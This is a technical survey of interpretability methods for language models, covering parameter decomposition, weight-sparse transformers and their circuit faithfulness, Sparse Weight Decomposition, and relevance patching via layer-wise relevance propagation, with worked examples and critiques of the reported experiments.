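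The settings matter too, although less than they did for APD. A new model usually requires adjusting six of them, and the importance coefficient and the two learning rates need the most tuning. If the importance coefficient is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. In SPD, a high coefficient also split the output matrix of the 50-neuron network into about 100 pieces, as APD did. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of that splitting to a detail of the code that allowed negative masks.

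A rank-one piece of one matrix is also rarely a whole mechanism, so the subcomponents have to be grouped. In the small networks the groups were obvious. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues merge subcomponents to minimise

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and rᵢ is its number of subcomponents. The logarithm is the cost of naming a group, and α sets the cost of describing its contents. Merging two subcomponents that always act together saves one name at each of those tokens. Merging two that never act together saves almost nothing, and makes every use of the group more costly to describe.

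One group contains subcomponents from two attention layers that all respond to opening angle brackets. But the researchers did not tune α carefully and seldom used the groups, since most subcomponents made sense individually. The procedure also counts only how often subcomponents are important at the same token. It may therefore fail to group an induction head's query and key subcomponents, which may never be important at the same token.

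## Factorising a weight matrix into two sparse matrices

SVD produces units that connect to every neuron in a layer, and VPD needs a long training run to find its units. Yan and colleagues introduced Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) in August 2026 to find units that have fewer connections and need almost no training. SWD factorises an existing weight matrix into two matrices with many zeros. The idea comes from an experiment in which researchers trained language models to have few connections from the start.

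### Models trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share of weights kept during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many channels, so the constraint should discourage superposition.

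Sparse training makes units clearer but doesn't identify circuits, so these must be selected afterwards. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they learned a mask that selects neurons, attention channels and the individual residual-stream coordinates that a layer reads or writes. They fixed everything the mask left out at its average over the training text and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well.

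The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model.

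Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, the researchers chose which circuits to interpret because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each, including time removing leftover nodes by hand.

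The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because GPUs process scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach frontier models. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that Barez and colleagues still described as a challenge in November 2026.

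### Circuits that the full model may not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than a dense one, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. But several tests suggested that the circuits did not match what the full models computed.

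Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. The models had learned to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she". Drori changed the right answer to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, then pruned the models for this new task. About 30 nodes were enough to give these answers over 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the real task. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the models in training, so pruning apparently assembled it from parts that normally do other things.

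Circuits for sensible tasks had similar problems. In one circuit for the pronoun task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. In a circuit for a simplified form of IOI, one node activated negatively on female names, but in the full model it activated positively on male names.

The simplified IOI task also gave the clearest evidence that pruning can find the wrong mechanism. A typical prompt is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", with "him" as the answer. The two people in the pruning prompts always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by using the opposite of the second person's. The full model evidently matched the first person's gender, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori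 ran the pruning from 100 random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used the opposite of the second person's gender, and they almost always failed when both people had the same gender.

Normalisation may explain part of this. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step scales it back up, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another.

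These are faults in the selection step, and Drori agrees that they are weak evidence about whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. Drori also switched units off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues reported that their own circuits were not fully faithful by a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text. They argued that averages seldom make a circuit look better than it is. Nobody has yet reported whether the nonsense task also works with averages.

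### Testing weights one at a time

One way to avoid the dispute is to study sparse weights without selecting a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one MLP weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs as candidate rules for those places. For one weight, the best rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

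To score a rule, they compared how much of the damage disappears when the weight works only where the rule holds (recovery) and only where it does not hold (inverse). The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0008, inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and held at no more than half of all positions. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that met both conditions.

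| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same stories. Few weights in the dense model had a reliable rule, while nearly a tenth of those in the sparse model did. The study did no pruning, so pruning cannot explain the difference. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in either sparse model had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, because the rules mostly depended on one to three neighbouring tokens. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and leave out what it contributes.

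### Splitting W into A and B

Yan and colleagues wanted sparse connections without training a new model. They approximate a trained weight matrix as

W ≈ AB

where A has one column for each unit and B has one row. Unit i reads its input h through column i of A, which gives the activation zᵢ = h · Aᵢ, and writes zᵢ times row i of B. The layer's output is the sum over all units, so changing one activation changes only that unit's term. The number of nonzero entries in A and B together may not exceed a cap K, usually expressed as a sparsity

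s = 1 − K / (number of entries in W)

For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2), which held activations in the two-neuron example, could instead hold weights from three inputs to two outputs. Two sparse units reproduce it exactly:

| Unit | Reads | Writes to | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs 1 and 3 | Both outputs | 4 |
| 2 | Inputs 2 and 3 | Output 2 | 3 |

SVD also splits this matrix into two parts, but each part uses all three inputs and both outputs, for a total of ten connections.

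With large matrices, the cap generally rules out an exact match. SWD therefore minimises the average error in the layer's output,

‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h from a sample of text. This puts the errors where they do least harm. Suppose one input is typically 10 and another typically 0.1. An error of 0.1 in a weight on the first input changes the output by 1, while an error of 1 in a weight on the second changes it by only 0.1. Measured on the weights alone, the second squared error is 100 times larger than the first. Measured on the output, it is 100 times smaller.

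SWD can also run without text by minimising ‖W − AB‖² instead. At s = 0.75, this version had a smaller relative error in the weights of one GPT-2 matrix (0.366, compared with 0.415) but predicted text less well. Because it needs no data, researchers could in principle apply it at every step of a model's training to follow how circuits form, though Yan and colleagues have not tried this.

### The alternating solver

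The minimisation is NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate solver, Double Sparse Factorization, which Boža and Macko developed to compress models. The solver updates A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, and repeats the pair of updates 40 times for GPT-2 small and 8 times for the larger models.

Each update repeats three steps. A least-squares step finds the best values for the matrix, ignoring the cap. A thresholding step keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The third step records the difference between these two results and feeds it into the next least-squares step, so the two results gradually move closer together. Once the alternation ends, the solver freezes the positions of all nonzero entries and refits the values in one of the two matrices.

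Most tests on GPT-2 small use the MLP output matrix of layer 8, which SWD splits into 768 units. The published settings for s = 0.5 imply that an average unit reads from 1,344 of the 3,072 neurons and writes to 192 of the 768 residual stream dimensions. That makes 1,536 connections, compared with 3,840 for an SVD part. At s = 0.75, the average unit still reads from 576 neurons. The units are sparser than SVD parts, but one could hardly explain them neuron by neuron, the way Gao and colleagues explained their string-closing circuit.

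### Ranking, keeping and ablating

The factorisation does not depend on any task, and selection comes afterwards. The score of unit i is the average, over the task's training prompts, of

max(0, zᵢ · ∂g/∂zᵢ)

where g is the logit difference. The product estimates how much g would fall if zᵢ were zero, so this is a form of attribution patching that uses zero in place of a changed prompt. Units that lower the right answer's score get zero, so the ranking leaves out anything that acts like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

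Yan and colleagues then test the top k units on new prompts in two ways. In the keep test, they fix all the other units at their average activations and calculate

sufficiency = (average logit difference with only the top k) / (average logit difference with all units)

The ablation test fixes the top k units at their averages and leaves the others alone. Necessity is the resulting fall in the average logit difference.

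The score multiplies a unit's activation by its gradient, but the tests fix units at their average activation, so a unit can score highly without affecting the test results. For example, a unit with an activation of 5 on every prompt and a gradient of 0.2 has a score of 1 and may rank near the top, but fixing it at its average of 5 changes nothing. Ranking units by how far their activations are from their average would avoid this and might give smaller circuits for every method in the comparison.

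### Replacing one matrix

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP output matrix in each of five models and compared SWD with transcoders and a variant of VPD. They trained the variant on the matrix's own output because the original VPD never approximated the matrix closely enough, even after 1.6 billion tokens of training. The table gives the number of tokens used to produce each replacement they used for circuits, with SWD at s = 0.5.

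| Model | SWD | Transcoders | VPD variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 | 2.0 million | 4.2 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 25 to 34 million | 4.2 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | 67 to 134 million | 200 million |

SWD therefore used less than 1% of the data in every case. None of the replacements raised the model's loss by much more than 0.002, and most comparisons are between replacements whose losses are within 0.001 of each other. The table lists tokens rather than compute, but the difference is so large that SWD almost certainly used much less compute too.

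The circuit tests on GPT-2 small used four tasks: IOI, completing Python documentation strings, choosing a gendered pronoun, and completing a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"). The tests on the Qwen models used the first three. Yan and colleagues counted a circuit's active edges, meaning the nonzero read and write weights of its selected units. At the same sufficiency or necessity, SWD circuits generally had far fewer active edges than the other methods' circuits, including in the 27-billion-parameter model.

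High sufficiency means little when only one matrix is being tested, because the rest of the model runs normally. The formula doesn't subtract the score that remains when every unit is ablated. If that score were 2.8 and the full score 3.0, an empty circuit would have a sufficiency of 0.93. This may be why three units from the version without data reached 0.96 on the documentation task. Necessity is more informative here because it measures what the selected units add to an otherwise working model.

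The comparison also uses transcoders to replace only the second of the MLP's two matrices, whereas they normally replace the whole MLP. When transcoders replaced the whole MLP and SWD factorised both matrices, SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive on several measures of sufficiency and on the number of units.

### What active edges measure

Counting edges inherently favours sparse factors, because their units have fewer connections. On the greater-than task, with units set to zero instead of their averages, an SWD circuit at s = 0.75 needed 12,303 edges to match the full score, and a transcoder circuit needed 184,320, about 15 times as many. An SWD unit here has 768 connections on average and a transcoder feature has 3,840, so the SWD circuit has about 16 units and the transcoder circuit has 48. Selecting fewer units accounts for a factor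 of three, and having fewer connections per unit accounts for the remaining factor of five. The replacement that the SWD circuit came from also had a somewhat higher loss.

Whether the extra factor of five makes a circuit easier to read depends on which connections are missing, because connections to neurons affect readability more than connections to the residual stream do.

Yan and colleagues used two controls to separate the effect of sparsity from that of simply rewriting the matrix in new units. Both reproduce W exactly and have 768 dense units. One is the full SVD. The other takes a random orthogonal matrix Q and sets

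B = Q and A = WQᵀ

so that AB = WQᵀQ = W. The researchers tried ten random matrices. If any exact rewriting gave small circuits, random factors should do as well as SWD.

Both controls needed more edges than SWD for the same sufficiency or necessity. Approximation error can't explain this, because the controls have almost none. But each dense unit counts as 3,840 edges, so the controls would need 2.5 times as many edges as SWD at s = 0.5 even if all three methods selected the same number of units. Counting units is therefore a better test of whether sparse factors separate a task's computation more cleanly. By that count, SWD still did better in most cases, but the controls were competitive on IOI and at low levels of necessity on the documentation task. Much of SWD's advantage on IOI therefore comes from how edges are counted.

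The raw neurons would be a more demanding control, but Yan and colleagues did not test them on this matrix. Each neuron can be treated as a unit of W that reads one coordinate (itself) and writes to 768. That gives it 769 connections, half as many as the average SWD unit has at s = 0.5. Using neurons as the units also reproduces W exactly and needs no data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that single neurons can compete with sparse autoencoder features, so SWD might not beat them either.

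### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2 small

A model can easily tolerate errors in one matrix, so Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. The factors had 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32% as many as the original matrices. They compared this model with a sparse-weight model that they trained from scratch, using Gao and colleagues' method and the same number of nonzero weights.

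| Model | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SWD | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| SWD after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

Fine-tuning changed the values of the nonzero entries but not their positions, so each unit kept the same connections. The researchers plot the original GPT-2's loss as a line but do not give its value, so it is uncertain how much the replacement still increases the loss. The token counts also leave out the text on which OpenAI had already trained GPT-2. This omission is reasonable if the aim is to explain an existing model, but the counts don't show that SWD learns a language model from less data.

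Fine-tuning also makes the circuits harder to interpret as explanations of GPT-2. It trained the factors to predict text, not to reproduce GPT-2's outputs, so the fine-tuned model could reach a similar loss while computing some answers differently.

On the greater-than and pronoun tasks, the two sparse models needed similar numbers of edges to reach the same performance. On IOI and the documentation task, ablating the circuit in the model trained from scratch barely lowered the score and sometimes raised it, whereas the SWD circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

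This is weak evidence against sparse training. In the model trained from scratch, only MLP neurons could belong to a circuit, whereas SWD also has units in the attention matrices. The IOI circuit found by hand consists of attention heads, so removing MLP neurons may leave that circuit intact. The model was also much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues evaluated it just over halfway through its training schedule. If the model could barely do IOI at that point, no ablation could have lowered its score by much.

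### What the units respond to

Yan and colleagues checked the meaning of only six units. They factorised the MLP output matrices in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, ranked the 9,208 usable units for the greater-than task, and chose the top two from each of layers 6, 8 and 10. GPT-5.5 then summarised the 20 passages of ordinary text on which each unit was most active. Four units responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. The other two responded to punctuation and to names of species.

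These results are encouraging but hard to generalise from. The six units rank between 32nd and 129th in overall importance, so none of the top 31 is included. The passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and most of the published examples seem to be about lobsters, with many body lengths and dates of discovery. Units unrelated to the task might often look numerical on such text. Labelling some randomly chosen units would show how often that happens.

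Yan and colleagues also ran two tests of single units. In attention head 9.3, removing one query unit moved most of the attention to the first token and changed individual attention weights by up to 0.775. They selected this example by screening 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and unit pair. In the second test, they edited GPT-2 along the direction that one unit reads, to strengthen "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The edit raised the logit difference by 0.216, from 3.26, and hardly affected seven unrelated prompts. It was more precise than fine-tuning or an edit through a random unit, but less precise than an edit based on the prompt's own activations.

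Even units with clear meanings may not be the only reasonable ones. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units can depend on the objective, the sample of text, the starting point and the cap. In the small example above, the two units have seven connections in total, but so does the trivial factorisation in which each unit writes to a single output, with A = W and B the identity matrix, so the cap does not favour either. The solver starts close to the trivial solution, with the identity as one factor and a pruned copy of W as the other, so repeated runs may produce the same units even if others are equally reasonable. A better test would factorise the same matrix from different starting points and different samples of text, then check whether the same units ranked highest for a given task.

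## Relevance patching compared with gradients

Attribution patching can misjudge a unit when the gradient at the original prompt poorly predicts the effect of larger changes in activation. Relevance patching (RelP), by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces that gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for explaining predictions. RelP only scores and selects existing units, which can be heads, neurons or learned features. CLT-RelP applies it to the features of cross-layer transcoders.

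### Sharing an output among its inputs

Bach and colleagues developed LRP in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction. It starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to unit j, zⱼ is the sum of the contributions to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. If two inputs contributed 8 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 5, they receive relevances of 4 and 1. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

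The shares can become very large when contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel. With contributions of 12 and −11.9, the same relevance of 5 splits into 600 and −595. A variant called the ε-rule limits this by adding a small number to the denominator, which slightly breaks conservation. Another variant, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions.

An input's propagation coefficient, ρ, is its relevance divided by its activation. Suppose the contributions of 8 and 2 came from activations of 2 and 1 with weights of 4 and 2, and the unit is the network's output, so its relevance is 10. The inputs then receive relevances of 8 and 2, so their coefficients are 4 and 2. These are the weights, which are also the gradients. In a linear network, LRP's coefficients therefore match the gradients, and any difference between them comes from the nonlinear steps.

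### Rules for transformers

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs at all. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list rules for every type of layer:

| Layer | Computes | Treated as constant |
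|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / scale | The scale |
| Activation function (GELU, SiLU) | x · Φ(x) or x · σ(x) | Φ(x) or σ(x) |
| Attention | Weighted sum of earlier positions | The attention weights |
| Gate | x · g(x) | Half of the product |
| Linear | Wx | Nothing |

A program can apply these rules by running the model normally and treating the listed terms as constants when it computes gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes the result as a replacement model with the same forward pass and a different backward pass.

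Most of the rules exist to conserve relevance. Suppose a normalisation step without mean subtraction divides the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, giving a first output of 0.85. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 0.54 for the first input and −0.54 for the second. These sum to zero rather than 0.85, because doubling the whole vector would leave the output unchanged. Treating the root mean square as a constant gives the first input the full 0.85.

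Gates cause the opposite problem. Many recent models multiply two signals inside each MLP. If the signals are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but input times gradient gives 12 to each signal, or 24 in total. The half rule gives each signal 6. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* proves that without this correction, relevance doubles every time a path goes through a gated MLP.

With an equal split, the relevance each factor receives depends on how the product is grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this weakness with 2 × 3 × 4. The three factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero would remove the whole 24. This does not happen within a single gated MLP under the rules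 above, because only two factors remain once σ(x) is held constant.

You et al. also tested two ways of handling attention in BERT, a 2018 language model. They measured how well the relevance of each input token correlated with the effect of masking that token. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 when they treated the attention weights as constants and 0.22 when they also passed relevance through the weights. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost the same (0.26 and 0.25).

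Treating attention weights as constants gives queries and keys no relevance, so this rule suits some circuits better than others. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers, so the rule would miss their main effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used ordinary gradients for attention in their experiments instead of this rule.

### Replacing the gradient

RelP estimates the effect of a unit u as

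ĉ(u) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · ρ(u)

where ρ(u) comes from the original prompt x. It takes no more passes than attribution patching.

A single GELU shows how attribution patching and RelP differ. GELU multiplies its input by Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the input is −0.75 on the original prompt and 2 on the changed one. The output rises from −0.17 to 1.95, a change of 2.12. The gradient at −0.75 is only 0.0008, because that input is very close to the lowest point of the GELU curve, so attribution patching estimates a change of 2.75 × 0.0008, or 0.002. LRP treats Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 as a constant, so RelP estimates a change of 2.75 × 0.227, or 0.62. This is less than a third of the true change, but it is large enough that the unit doesn't look irrelevant.

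| Input changes from | to | True change | Gradient estimate | Relevance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −2.12 | −2.98 | −2.69 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.098 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.001 | 0.170 |

The estimates depend on which prompt supplies the coefficient, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes it from the changed prompt. The gradient is more accurate for small changes, as the third row shows. The relevance estimate is exact when the new value is zero, because Φ(x) is the slope of the line from the origin to the curve.

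Integrated gradients could recover the exact change here by averaging the gradient along the path from −0.75 to 2, but this would require several backward passes.

The advantage also depends on the activation function. For a ReLU, the term that LRP treats as a constant is 0 or 1, the same as the gradient. Like attribution patching, RelP therefore scores both units zero in the earlier ReLU example where either unit alone is enough.

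### Agreement with activation patching on IOI

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The changed prompt in each pair swapped the subject and the indirect object. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for gradients and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
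| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
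| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP improves on gradients most for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, gradients were useless there (0.006) and RelP was nearly perfect (0.956), but the gain in Gemma2-2B was small. For attention outputs, gradients already worked well in most models and were slightly better than RelP in GPT-2 small.

In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP did better than gradients for all three components but never exceeded 0.622. This is a concern because activation patching takes the most compute in large models, so that is where researchers most need a good estimate.

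A single component can strongly influence these correlations. Attribution patching is known to be unreliable for the first MLP in GPT-2 small, which works almost like an extension of the token embedding. If that MLP has a large effect, a bad estimate for it alone could explain much of the low correlation of 0.195. Attribution patching might then rank the other MLPs better than one would expect from that correlation.

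Another approach is to keep the gradient and correct it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. In the GELU example, this term is 1.64, which brings the estimate much closer to the true 2.12 than RelP's 0.62.

However, a unit's activation function is rarely the main source of error in a whole network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network differed from that of a neuron's activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the activation function alone made the estimates worse. The GELU example therefore shows how RelP works but probably does not explain most of RelP's gain, since RelP also changes the coefficients in every later layer.

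For the five most important components on IOI in GPT-2 small, the second-order correction reduced the average error from 18.1% to 12.0% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.0%, compared with 3.3% for integrated gradients. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

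This accuracy requires more computation. The five-step version needs ten backward passes per head for each prompt, whereas RelP scores every unit with one. Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only heads whose second-order term is large compared with the first-order estimate. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked 7th under activation patching but 27th under attribution patching, and the correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang did not compare their method with RelP, but the correction may be most useful for attention heads, where RelP helps least.

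### Pruning weights by relevance

LRP can also score individual weights by the relevance that flows through them. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to remove weights from language models without retraining. Pruning compresses the model when the scores are computed on general text, and leaves a circuit for a single task when they are computed on prompts for that task.

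The compression experiment removed half the weights in each row of the matrices and compared LRP with Wanda, a simpler method based on the sizes of weights and activations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over a set of general tasks.

| Model | Perplexity: full / Wanda / LRP | Accuracy (%): full / Wanda / LRP |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7.98 / 11.52 / 11.85 | 48.7 / 45.5 / 44.7 |
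| Llama-2-7B | 5.48 / 6.94 / 7.14 | 59.7 / 55.9 / 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 / 9.86 / 9.82 | 63.9 / 57.1 / 55.2 |

Wanda was slightly better than LRP overall, but LRP did better when Hatefi and colleagues used more reference text. Removing the smallest weights was much worse, with a perplexity of 206.82 for Llama-3-8B.

LRP did better at isolating a task. In OPT-125M, a language model about as large as GPT-2 small, it found sparser IOI circuits than Wanda or gradients when each method used the weight ranking that worked best for it. This is plausible because LRP starts from the model's output, which Wanda does not use. Circuits of single weights were also generally sparser than circuits of whole neurons and heads, but they are not necessarily easier to read, because a person has to work out what thousands of weights do.

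Hatefi and colleagues also used relevance to reduce unwanted behaviour. They scored each neuron by its relevance on general text minus its relevance on 93 prompts that had produced toxic text, then deleted the 100 neurons with the lowest scores, about 0.3% of the total. Average toxicity fell and perplexity did not rise. In a similar test, deleting about 7,000 weights made the model repeat itself less. The published results for individual prompts come from the same prompts they used to choose what to delete, so these results are weak evidence about new prompts.

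A pruning score also depends on the output used to compute it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before answering. Pruning by importance to the final answer token destroyed their reasoning accuracy but hardly changed their perplexity. The study could not locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled each other out.

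### Agreement circuits without learned features

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the subject–verb agreement test of Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, with the same SAE features. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which used ten steps for each score. RelP did somewhat better when the units were neurons, or when the researchers removed the error nodes of the attention and MLP autoencoders. Even with RelP, circuits of neurons needed far more units than circuits of features.

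*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 study from Transluce, closed the gap by also changing what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used coordinates of the MLP's output, after the output matrix mixes the neurons together. The study used the activations before that matrix, where each neuron is still separate. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

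Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the rest of the gap between MLP neurons and SAE features. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's task performance. The researchers selected the neurons using 300 prompt pairs and tested them on 40 new ones. RelP hardly improved circuits of SAE features, so part of the features' earlier advantage came from how researchers scored the neurons. Results on two Gemma models also supported using MLP activations.

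These circuits contain only MLP neurons, not attention. RelP may also help only when the units are small. On the MIB benchmark, where the units are heads and whole MLPs, it had an average CMD of 0.08 in Llama, the same as plain edge attribution patching. Integrated gradients scored 0.10, and on IOI alone the three methods tied.

RelP can also work without a changed prompt by multiplying the activation itself by the coefficient. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses this version to find neurons involved in agreement, but treats the scores only as hypotheses about which neurons have a causal effect.

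The Transluce researchers used the same version on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which RelP selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups matched those that others had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made it name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

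This is good evidence that finding small circuits and controlling behaviour through them do not require factorised features. The evidence on readability is weaker, because the researchers labelled only 9% of the selected neurons and some labels fit loosely. For example, a neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

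Learned features could still be worth using if they make the selected units easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues collected ratings in which people found features much easier to interpret than neurons. But those neurons were not the MLP activations that worked best in Llama, so a fair comparison would have people rate the units from a feature circuit and an equally faithful neuron circuit.

### Splitting a neuron by the circuits that feed it

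Relevance can also help to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each meaning reaches the neuron through a different circuit. For the 100 images that activate a neuron k most strongly, they calculate the contribution of every neuron i in the layer below:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where A is a neuron's activation. In a network of ReLUs, this is a simple form of LRP.

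Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on both a picture of a dog and a picture of a maze, but three lower neurons contribute (4, 1, 0) to it on the dog and (0, 1, 4) on the maze. These contributions distinguish the two pictures even though the activation is the same. PURE groups images with similar contributions into clusters and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. For a new image, it calculates the contributions and chooses the nearest cluster.

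Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. They split one neuron into a virtual neuron for lipstick and another for boars. To measure the results, they cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a model that places similar images close together. PURE separated the images more clearly than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer, and almost as well as comparing the crops directly with DINOv2, an image model.

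Activations do worse at grouping images because they reflect everything in the picture. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and its images also contained boats or aeroplanes. These objects changed the layer's activations but mattered little to that neuron, so contributions better measured which images belonged together.

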